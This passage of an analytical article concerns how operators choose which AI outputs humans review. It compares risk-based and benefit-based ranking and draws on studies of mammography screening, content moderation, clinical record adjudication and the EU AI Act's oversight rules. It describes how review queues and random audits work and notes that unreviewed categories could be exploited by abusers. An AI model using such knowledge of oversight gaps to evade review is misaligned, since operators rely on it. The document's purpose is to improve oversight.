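Reviewing everything prevents 160 harms in any order, as the bottom row shows. In random order, the number of harms prevented rises in proportion to the number of reviews. With the actual budget of 2,000 reviews, the benefit ranking prevents 120 harms, which is 60 more than the risk ranking and 88 more than random choice. Reviewers who followed the risk ranking would need about 4,300 reviews to prevent as many.

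The differences between rows show when to stop reviewing. Under the benefit ranking, the second 2,000 reviews prevent 50 more harms, the third 2,000 prevent 20 more, the fourth prevent none, and the last 2,000 add 30 harms. The operator should therefore stop at around 6,000 reviews, even if reviewers have time for more. These figures depend on reviewers doing equally well with short and long queues, so they are least reliable for workloads far from the one in the experiment.

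The horizontal axis can also show hours or money. *Qini Curves for Multi-Armed Treatment Rules* (Sverdrup, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the curve to a choice between several treatments with different costs. In its example with synthetic data, a budget of 0.2 gives a gain of 0.54 with one treatment, 0.60 with the other, and 0.75 when each case can get whichever treatment suits it better.

An operator might have a similar choice between a quick check and a specialist's review. Suppose a quick check of an output takes 3 minutes and prevents 0.3 units of harm, and a specialist's review takes 20 minutes and prevents 1.0. The specialist's review prevents 0.7 more units in 17 more minutes, or about 0.04 units a minute. If a quick check of another output would prevent 0.05 units a minute, the operator should spend the time there first.

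### Reducing the curve to one number

To compare rankings across all budgets, Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, start from the quantity

TOC(u) = average effect among the top share u − average effect among all cases.

TOC stands for "targeting operator characteristic". In the example, reviewing an output prevents 0.016 harms on average. Among the top fifth of the benefit ranking the average is 0.060, so TOC(0.2) is 0.044. For the risk ranking it is 0.030 − 0.016 = 0.014. The rank-weighted average treatment effect adds up these differences over all values of u, with weights α(u):

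∫ α(u) · TOC(u) du, for u from 0 to 1.

A ranking unrelated to the effect of review scores zero. With α(u) = u, the result is the Qini coefficient, the area between the uplift curve and the straight line for random order. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives 70 harms per 10,000 outputs for the benefit ranking and 34 for the risk ranking. These figures are how many more harms each ranking prevents than random choice, averaged over every possible budget.

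Setting α(u) = 1 gives AUTOC, which depends much more on the top of the list than the Qini coefficient does. AUTOC's weights are 3.6 for an output at the top 1 percent mark, zero at about 37 percent, and −1 for the last output, while the Qini coefficient's fall evenly from 0.5 to −0.5. In simulations by Yadlowsky and colleagues, AUTOC was better at detecting a useful ranking when only a tenth of cases responded to treatment, and the Qini coefficient was better when at least half did. An operator that knows it can review a fifth of its outputs doesn't need either measure, because it can compare rankings at u = 0.2.

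Whether one ranking looks better than another can depend on the measure. Yadlowsky and colleagues compared two rankings of internet users on data from advertising experiments, using 320,000 people for training and another 320,000 for testing. One ranked people by how likely they were to visit a site without seeing an ad, and the other by the ad's estimated effect on them. Both did better than random order. For visits, the effect ranking's AUTOC was 25 percent higher, a statistically clear difference, but the Qini coefficients were almost equal, at 0.0058 and 0.0059. The effect ranking did better only when the budget covered less than about a tenth of the people.

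They also tested five rankings of patients for intensive blood pressure treatment, using the SPRINT and ACCORD BP trials. They trained the rankings that needed it on one trial and tested them on the other. None of the five, whether based on risk or on estimated benefit, clearly beat random order in either trial. This is a reason to be cautious about the large advantage that Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa later reported for treating by benefit. All the ACCORD patients had diabetes and none of the SPRINT patients did, so a ranking could work in one trial and fail in the other. An operator should likewise test its ranking on outputs from later months than the ones used to build it.

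### What a log of handovers can show

Some operators have no experiment, only a log from a system that hands cases to people. When the log holds both the person's and the AI's answers to those cases, Palomba and colleagues score the effect of each handover as 1 if only the person was right, −1 if only the AI was right, and 0 otherwise.

Researchers more often report how much handovers raise accuracy over all cases, which makes the effect look smaller. If a system hands over 10 percent of its cases and overall accuracy rises by 2 points, accuracy on the cases it handed over rises by 20 points.

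Palomba and colleagues applied this to seven deferral methods on five datasets. When the most accurate method for each dataset handed a tenth of cases to people, they were right more often than the AI by about 27 percentage points on small pictures and 30 on offensive tweets. On pictures of galaxies, handing over a tenth had no clear effect, and handing over more than 30 percent lowered accuracy.

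With chest X-rays, handing over a fifth of cases raised accuracy by 26 points for male patients. The gain for female patients was smaller and could have been due to chance. Palomba and colleagues conclude that the system benefited men but not women. However, they did not report a direct test of the difference between the two groups, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion.

Such a log has no human answers for the cases the AI kept, so it can show whether people improved the cases they got, but not whether another rule would have chosen cases where review helped more. In the 10,000-output example, a complete log from the risk queue would show the 60 harms averted, but it would have no human answers for outputs that only the benefit ranking would have selected.

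The AI's answers to the handed-over cases can be missing too, for instance because the model is expensive to run or its owner will not share them with an auditor. In that situation, Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, the comparison around a cutoff described earlier. Suppose the system hands over every case that scores above 0.7. The AI's accuracy approaches 80 percent as scores rise toward 0.7, and people's accuracy approaches 86 percent as scores fall toward it. If nothing else changes at 0.7, handover raises accuracy there by 6 points. To estimate this gap, the researchers fit a line to the nearby cases on each side and compare the two lines at the cutoff.

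The estimate applies only near the cutoff, because that is where some cases went to a person and similar ones did not. At a score of 0.95, every case went to a person. The AI might have been right on 75 percent of them or on 30 percent, and extending the trend from scores below 0.7 would be a guess. The comparison can also fail at the cutoff, for example if staff lower some scores to just under 0.7 to keep cases out of the queue.

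An operator can use the gap to decide which way to move the cutoff. On synthetic data, when the system handed over 80 percent of cases, handover lowered accuracy at the cutoff by 36 points, a sign that the system was handing over too many. When it handed over 40 percent, handover raised accuracy at the cutoff by 49 points, a sign that the system was handing over too few. Overall accuracy was highest in between, where the gap was close to zero. On the real datasets, most of the gaps were too uncertain to guide a decision. If people have no time for more cases, a positive gap is normal and does not mean the cutoff is wrong.

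### How much review to leave to chance

Random review provides the best evidence, but the same reviews could have prevented more harm on other outputs. In the 10,000-output example, a month of fully random review prevents 32 harms, 88 fewer than the 120 that following the benefit ranking would have prevented.

A mixed design allows fewer extra harms than full randomization. The operator could review a random 90 percent of the 2,000 top-ranked outputs and a random 2.5 percent of the other 8,000. That is still 2,000 reviews, and they prevent about 109 harms. The operator can estimate how much harm top-ranked outputs do without review from the 200 that go out unreviewed. This design needs about five months to estimate the review effect among top-ranked outputs as precisely as one fully random month would, but it allows about 55 extra harms in that time, compared with 88 in the random month.

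Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, look for the best designs of this kind. They give each person a probability p of receiving help, and choose the probabilities to minimize the average of

1/p + 1/(1 − p),

while staying within the budget and keeping targeting above a set level. The smaller this average, the more precisely the design can estimate the average effect of help. The sum is 4 when p is 0.5, about 11 when p is 0.9, and about 101 when p is 0.99. Going from 99 to 90 percent for the people in greatest need therefore gives up little targeting and makes the estimate much more precise.

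A test of the approach used simulated effects of help and records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, covering 9,213 people eligible for housing assistance and 76,052 people released from jail. Designs that kept 90 percent of the best possible targeting needed about 1.5 to 3 times as many people as an ordinary randomized trial. A regression discontinuity needed 4 to 10 times as many, and would have measured the effect only at the cutoff. In the best designs, the probability of receiving help rose with need along an S-shaped curve, and who received help was most uncertain near the cutoff.

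Wilder and Welle targeted by need, but their method works with any score, including an estimated review effect. Their sample sizes are for estimating one average effect, so comparing the effects of review on different kinds of output would take more data.

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, always audits some tax returns at random, separately from its audits of suspicious returns. It randomly audits about 15,000 returns a year, according to Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. It uses these audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train the model that flags suspicious returns. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, and the number of random audits has been falling. Random review of AI outputs could face similar pressure, because reviewers find nothing wrong with most of the outputs.

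Henderson and colleagues used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate other ways of choosing returns. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in a lot of money but gave badly biased estimates of total underpayment. Adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias. They also propose a method that gives riskier returns a higher chance of an audit, then weights each result by one over that chance. This removes the bias and collects a similar amount of money, though the estimates vary more from year to year.

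Random audits show how common errors are and can uncover kinds of error that the ranking misses. To measure the effect of reviewing top-ranked outputs, an operator also has to leave some of them unreviewed.

### When to test again

A test result can stop being valid when the AI model changes, and the operator may not know about the change because suppliers sometimes update a model without changing the name customers use to call it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, repeated some of its runs about five months later under a model name that was not tied to a fixed version, so it could not separate the effects of different settings from changes over time. Operators can reduce this problem by recording the exact version behind each output, where the supplier discloses it, and by comparing routing rules over the same weeks.

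Permanently leaving a random share of top-ranked outputs unreviewed helps the operator notice early when the effect of review changes. Suppose a new model makes fewer errors, and the effect of review on these outputs falls from 6 percentage points to 3. With 200 of them unreviewed each month, the operator would probably detect the change in about two months, provided it had already measured the old effect well.

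New reviewers or a new review screen require less new data than a new model, which changes both the harm that outputs do without review and the harm that remains after it. New reviewers or a new screen change only the harm that remains after review, so the operator can reuse its records of unreviewed outputs as long as the model and the mix of tasks stay the same.

### Estimating error rates instead of correcting outputs

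People also check AI outputs to find out how often a system is wrong. They can't estimate this directly from a review queue, because the queue isn't a representative sample. In the 10,000-output example, 12 percent of the risk queue is harmful, compared with 4 percent of all outputs.

Ye and colleagues study how to divide human labels among tasks when the goal is accurate estimates. For task q, let w be its importance, c the cost of one label, and A the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. With n labels, the estimate's expected squared error is A/n. The total weighted error is smallest when the number of labels for each task is proportional to

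√(w·A/c).

This can send people to very different outputs than a risk ranking would. Suppose one kind of output is wrong 90 percent of the time and another 50 percent, with equal importance and cost, and the AI's predictions don't help. For a yes-or-no question, A is the error rate times one minus the error rate, which gives 0.09 for the first kind and 0.25 for the second. The second kind should get about 1.7 times as many labels because its error rate is harder to estimate, whereas a risk ranking would send reviewers the first kind first.

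A is unknown at first, so the method of Ye and colleagues estimates it as labels come in. It collects three labels for each task, then repeatedly assigns the next label to the task where the expected reduction in error is largest relative to the cost. It raises the estimate of A for tasks with few labels, so that a few lucky labels don't make a hard task look easy.

In simulations with 100 questions and budgets of 1,000 to 2,000 labels, this method needed 18 to 23 percent fewer labels than an equal split to reach the same accuracy. On a real survey of 68 questions, where a language model had predicted each person's answers, it needed only 2.5 to 4.5 percent fewer, and only with budgets of about 2,000 labels or more. The survey questions differed less in difficulty, so an uneven split helped less. When Ye and colleagues made importance, cost and difficulty vary together, the method's error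 was up to 40 percent lower than that of an equal split.

Below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, the equal split did better on the survey, mainly because of yes-or-no questions. When the first answers to one of these happened to be nearly all the same, the question looked easy and got few further labels, even though its estimate was still wrong. Rare AI errors cause the same problem. If 2 percent of outputs are wrong, a sample of 20 will contain no errors about two times in three. An operator should therefore set a minimum number of labels for each kind of output before using early results to allocate the rest.

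## Why severe or unfamiliar harms may call for review by risk

An operator can measure the effect of review only for failures that have already happened many times. Nobody has a record of how often reviewers stop an AI agent from deleting a hospital's patient files, and an experiment on harms that rare would need more outputs than most operators produce. A risk score may still flag a command to delete those files, because people can foresee the damage without having seen it happen, and this may be the best argument for ranking by risk.

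Severity can differ between outputs by a factor of thousands, and catch rates seldom differ by that much. For example, alongside the invented outputs A, B and C from earlier, a fourth output, D, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing 50,000 units of harm, so its risk is 50. Reviewing B prevents 1.24 units of harm. If reviewers spoil good outputs as often as before, reviewing D prevents more than that whenever its catch rate is above about 3 percent. The operator doesn't know D's catch rate, but any guess from 5 to 95 percent puts D first for review.

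A supporter of benefit ranking can accept all of this. D comes first because its expected review effect is the largest, and a rough guess at the catch rate is enough to show it. The operator can then update the guess with simulated disasters. Suppose experts put the catch rate at 20 percent, and the operator gives their opinion the weight of four tests:

estimated catch rate = (errors caught + 4 × 0.20) / (errors tested + 4).

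If reviewers catch 3 of 16 simulated disasters, the estimated catch rate is 19 percent and the ranking stays the same. If they catch none of 100, the estimate falls to 0.8 percent and B moves ahead of D. Ranking by risk would keep D first in both cases.

Missing data affects risk scores too. A model trained on past harms has no basis for estimating the probability of a failure that has never occurred, so the 1 in 1,000 is a guess. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, D's risk is 0.5, and B should come first whatever the catch rate. Operators can avoid part of this problem without estimating a probability, either by setting fixed rules for actions that could do irreparable damage, such as deleting a database, or by flagging outputs unlike anything in their records.

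### Second readings in breast screening

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested risk-based routing on more than 100,000 women. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram in the screening programme. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only those rated 10 got a second reading. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

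| | AI support and routing | Two readings for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's goal of showing that the new system was at most 20 percent worse, but it did not establish that interval cancers fell, since the confidence interval includes an increase of 18 percent. The higher share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports a 29 percent rise in the rate of cancers detected at screening.

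Radiologists also had less reading to do. If a tenth of the mammograms score 10, for instance, screening 100 women takes 110 readings instead of 200, or 45 percent fewer.

The trial can't separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the AI's help with detection, and a radiologist still read every mammogram at least once. It also didn't test ranking by benefit. Such a ranking would probably have chosen many of the same mammograms for a second reading, because a second reader can find a missed cancer only where there is one. In Norwegian data, 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10 from the version of the software that MASAI used. When risk is this concentrated, differences in catch rate are unlikely to change the order.

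### Errors that reviewers cannot see

Interval cancers also show when a second reading doesn't help. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women who later had an interval cancer. They saw no sign of cancer in 82 cases (69 percent), even in hindsight. Another reader at the time would almost certainly have passed those images too.

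Ranking outputs by the benefit of review would direct second readers away from the errors people are worst at seeing, because reviewing those errors would achieve little. Critics can fairly object that these errors would then go unread and that nobody would be looking for them. But review and release are not the only options. An operator can also withhold an output or check it by some other method.

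For the four invented outputs, suppose that withholding a good output costs 4 units, the same as a false correction. The expected harm is then:

| Output | Chance wrong | Catch rate | Released | Reviewed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 6.0 | 5.5 | **1.6** |
| B | 20% | 70% | 2.0 | **0.8** | 3.2 |
| C | 2% | 50% | **0.2** | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| D | 0.1% | 20% | 50.0 | 40.2 | **4.0** |

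Only B should go to a reviewer. A is wrong so often that withholding it does the least harm. Even the improved screen described earlier, which raised A's catch rate to 40 percent, would leave 3.7 units after review. D is nearly always fine, but its rare errors are so harmful that withholding it is better than review unless reviewers catch more than about 92 percent of them. Few reviewers in the studies so far came close to that rate. For actions that could be catastrophic, denying the agent permission may therefore protect better than having a person approve its requests.

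The option to withhold also changes which reviews are worth most. Suppose an output is like A but has a catch rate of 90 percent. Its review effect is 5.3, more than four times B's. However, withholding it would limit the harm to 1.6, and reviewing it would limit the harm to 0.7, so review gains only 0.9 over withholding. That is less than the 1.24 gained by reviewing B instead of releasing it. An operator that is free to withhold should therefore compare review with the better of release and withholding.

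Withholding an output can also harm people, such as a patient whose prescription isn't renewed, and the result here depends heavily on the assumption that withholding D does 4 units of harm. If withholding D did 60 units of harm because a hospital system would stay down without it, review would again be the best choice.

### Checking another way

Good evidence for the third option now comes from breast screening. Gudmundsson (2026) explains in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* that magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) finds tumours that mammograms miss, but takes too many resources to offer to everyone. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the design of ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial that used an AI risk score to ration MRI. Women could join if their mammogram had been read as negative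 and their AI score was in the top 6.9 percent, and those who joined were randomly assigned to get an MRI or not.

*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports results for 1,315 women over 27 months. The researchers counted "early detection failures", meaning interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. There were 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it, so about 47 women needed an MRI to prevent one failure. If the two groups were about equal in size, these rates amount to about 17 cases without MRI and 3 with it. The difference is large, but its exact size is uncertain.

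A human reader had already looked at an image from each of these women and found nothing. Reading the same images again would have helped most of them very little, while a different test helped a great deal. The risk score was useful because it selected women for a test that could detect what the reader was prone to miss. For AI outputs, a similar check might be running the code, looking up the cited case in a legal database or phoning the customer.

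Fredrik Strand, the trial's senior author, and colleagues write that the score targets MRI at the women most likely to benefit. The trial doesn't quite show that, because it gave no MRIs to women with lower scores. Comparison with an older trial, DENSE, weakly supports the claim. DENSE chose women for MRI by breast density, and MRI prevented 4.1 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 19.4 in ScreenTrustMRI. But the two trials studied different populations, which may explain part of the gap.

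### How a social media platform orders its queue

Content moderation combines all three options. Meta explained in *How We Review Content* (2020) that its systems may remove a post automatically when they rate it as nearly certain to break the rules, and that less certain cases go to people. The order of the review queue depends on how much harm a post could cause, how quickly people are sharing it and how likely it is to break the rules, according to Meta's description, last updated in November 2024.

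Multiplying these three factors comes close to the definition of risk, with the number of viewers as part of the harm, so the queue is ordered by risk. None of the factors measures whether a reviewer would decide correctly, but Meta makes a rough judgment about the benefit of review when it chooses what enters the queue. Its software automatically removes many of the posts that people would merely confirm as violations, and Meta says its reviewers now concentrate on severe, nuanced, novel and complex content, where it thinks people tend to make better decisions than software.

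Reach deserves its place in any such ranking because, like severity, it can differ between posts by far more than catch rates do.

### Better risk scores from past reviews

A study of cancer treatment records shows how much an operator can gain from a better estimate of risk. Researchers who compare cancer drugs need to know each patient's line of therapy, meaning whether a treatment was the first, second or a later attempt. Clinicians work this out from the records by deciding at each change of drugs whether a new line began. That often depends on why the doctor changed the drugs, which may be missing from the records.

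Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, gave this task to GPT-5-mini for 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Clinicians had already settled every case, so the researchers could simulate review by revealing the clinicians' answers for a few patients at a time. They asked how many patients clinicians would have to review before at most 5 percent of all patients still had an uncorrected error:

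| Who gets reviewed first | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Random patients | 81.9% |
| Those with the lowest confidence reported by the model | 62.2% |
| Those with the least support in earlier reviews | 44.6% |
| Only patients whose assignments are wrong (a perfect guess) | 29.8% |

The third method needed 28 percent less review than ranking decisions by the model's own confidence. Confidence was a poor guide because the model rated its confidence at least 8 out of 10 for 96 percent of its decisions, so the ranking mostly reflected how long each patient's history was.

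The better method groups similar changes of treatment and looks at how clinicians classified them. Clinicians counted 485 of 488 switches to a different class of drug as a new line of treatment, so the model is probably right when it does the same. When patients repeated a certain two-drug combination, clinicians counted a new line in 8 of 17 cases, so either answer could easily be wrong. The method uses these records to set a starting estimate of the error rate, with the weight of four observations, as in the catch-rate example. The estimate moves toward the actual error rate as clinicians confirm or overturn similar decisions. The method then multiplies the chances that each decision about a patient is right to get a confidence score for that patient. Errors were concentrated enough for this to work well. Changes that involved a stem cell transplant made up 8.7 percent of all changes but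 34 percent of the model's errors.

An operator can't observe the true error rate and has to estimate when it reaches 5 percent. Clinicians using the better method's estimate would have stopped reviewing after a median of 56 percent of patients, when the true error rate was about 2 percent. Using the model's own confidence, they would have continued to 84 percent. In practice, the better method may therefore reduce the number of patients reviewed by about a third.

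Risk ranking succeeded here, but the study's design meant that ranking by benefit could not improve on it. Clinicians' answers counted as correct by definition, so review caught every error and made no false corrections. Every patient's errors also counted equally, so the review effect was the same as the chance of an error. In practice, a second clinician might disagree with the first about the contested changes at the top of the queue. Oni and colleagues, who work at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, also drew all their simulated groups from the same 136 patients, so results for other patients could differ more than the narrow confidence intervals suggest.

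### What one review does for other outputs

Each completed review in that study also went back to the model as a precedent for later cases. The review effect of a single output doesn't include this second kind of gain. Meta likewise trains its software on its reviewers' decisions. It says that when it mostly reviewed what users reported, many of the decisions weren't much use for training.

The gain from precedents can be small. In the simulations by Oni and colleagues, random review leaves an ordinary mix of patients unreviewed, so any rise in accuracy among them should come from the precedents. Accuracy rose from 68.8 percent after clinicians had reviewed 14 percent of patients to 71.0 percent after 42 percent. But a single discovery can prevent more harm than months of corrections. If a reviewer notices that a template states the wrong dose, and the operator fixes the template before the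 error reaches 500 more letters with an expected harm of 2 units each, that review has prevented 1,000 units of expected harm.

An operator should add the value of what it learns from review to the review effect, though this value doesn't clearly favour ranking by risk. Reviewing the riskiest outputs teaches the operator most about failures it already suspects. Random review, or review of outputs that look unfamiliar, is better at finding failures it doesn't suspect.

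Review may also deter people from misusing an AI system. The chance of getting caught is the chance of review times the catch rate. If an operator reviews 10 percent of requests and reviewers recognise 60 percent of abuses, an abuser faces a 6 percent chance of getting caught. In a category where reviewers recognise only 5 percent of abuses, reviewing every request gives a 5 percent chance and takes ten times the effort per request. On these figures, ranking by benefit deters misuse better, as long as it leaves no category entirely unreviewed. An abuser who learned that a category was never reviewed could misuse it freely, so each category needs some random review. It is unclear how much this deterrence matters, since workplaces in the OSHA study that were more likely to face an inspection did not become safer before the inspector came.

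Some people want a human to review high-risk outputs so that somebody is responsible for them. This makes sense only if the reviewer can do something about the errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and so creates an illusion of control. A clerk who approves 400 fluent legal summaries a day would take the blame for errors they had no real chance of finding. It would be fairer to hold a manager responsible for the routing rule and for the decision to release outputs that nobody reads.

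### What the EU's AI Act requires

An operator may have a legal duty to provide human oversight whatever its effect. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which are classified by their use, such as screening job applicants, and not by how risky a single output is. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output in any particular situation and stop the system safely. They must also be enabled to remain aware of automation bias.

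These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Of the standards for high-risk systems, only the one on quality management had appeared by October 2026.

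Article 14 mostly doesn't prescribe which outputs a person must read, so it seems to allow ranking outputs by the difference review makes. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and review that catches nothing does little for that aim. But people must be able to override any output, including outputs ranked too low to be sent to them, so an operator using this ranking would still need a way for staff to pull out an output that worries them.

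Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage to a database, is an exception. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. If each person independently rejects 40 percent of false matches, two people will both confirm 36 percent of them, while one person alone would confirm 60 percent. If each also wrongly rejects 5 percent of true matches, almost 10 percent of true matches will be rejected by at least one person. These figures hold only if neither person sees the other's decision first.

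It will be hard to tell whether an operator complies with human oversight requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are no clear standards yet for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. Tests could reasonably start by measuring how often reviewers catch errors and how often they wrongly change correct outputs. An operator also needs these measurements to rank outputs by how much review improves them.

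### People whose errors are hard to fix

Benefit ranking can also be unfair. Suppose a platform's AI gets 5 percent of decisions wrong in each of two languages, and reviewers catch 70 percent of the errors in the first language but only 20 percent in the second, because few of them speak it well. With 2,000 reviews, the platform could correct:

| Reviews | First language | Second language | Total |
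|---|---|---|---|
| All in the first language | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Split evenly | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| Split evenly, with fluent reviewers for both | 35 | 30 | 65 |

Ranking by benefit leads to the first row, where speakers of the second language get no corrections. The problem then persists, because without reviews the platform collects no evidence that better reviewers would help. Ranking by risk would treat the two languages alike, but an equal share of reviews does little for people if the reviewers can't understand their posts. The low catch rate is due to the platform's staff, so the platform can change it. With a catch rate of 60 percent, as the last row assumes, reviewers would correct three times as many errors for these speakers as with the even split alone, and nearly as many errors overall as in the first row.

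Meta's recent cuts to human moderation show that this concern is current. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years. According to OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, the company had replaced about half of its human moderation by June and was aiming for more than 90 percent by late 2026. Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports that employees told the Guardian in November about "skeleton teams" and AI systems that miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. They also said that users have more trouble getting wrong decisions reversed.

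Meta disputes that its moderation is broken, saying that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. Both sides could be right, because an average over all posts can improve while decisions in smaller languages get worse. Meta's figures also compare AI with people, so they don't show how much human review of the AI would add. Readers could judge that if Meta reported how many wrong decisions remain in each language, with and without review.

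Ranking by risk can also leave some groups with too little review. If a risk score is trained on complaints, groups that rarely complain will appear low-risk, and the errors that affect them will be at the bottom of the review queue. Under either ranking, an operator can guard against this by reviewing at least a minimum share of each group's outputs, chosen at random, and tracking the harm that remains in each group.
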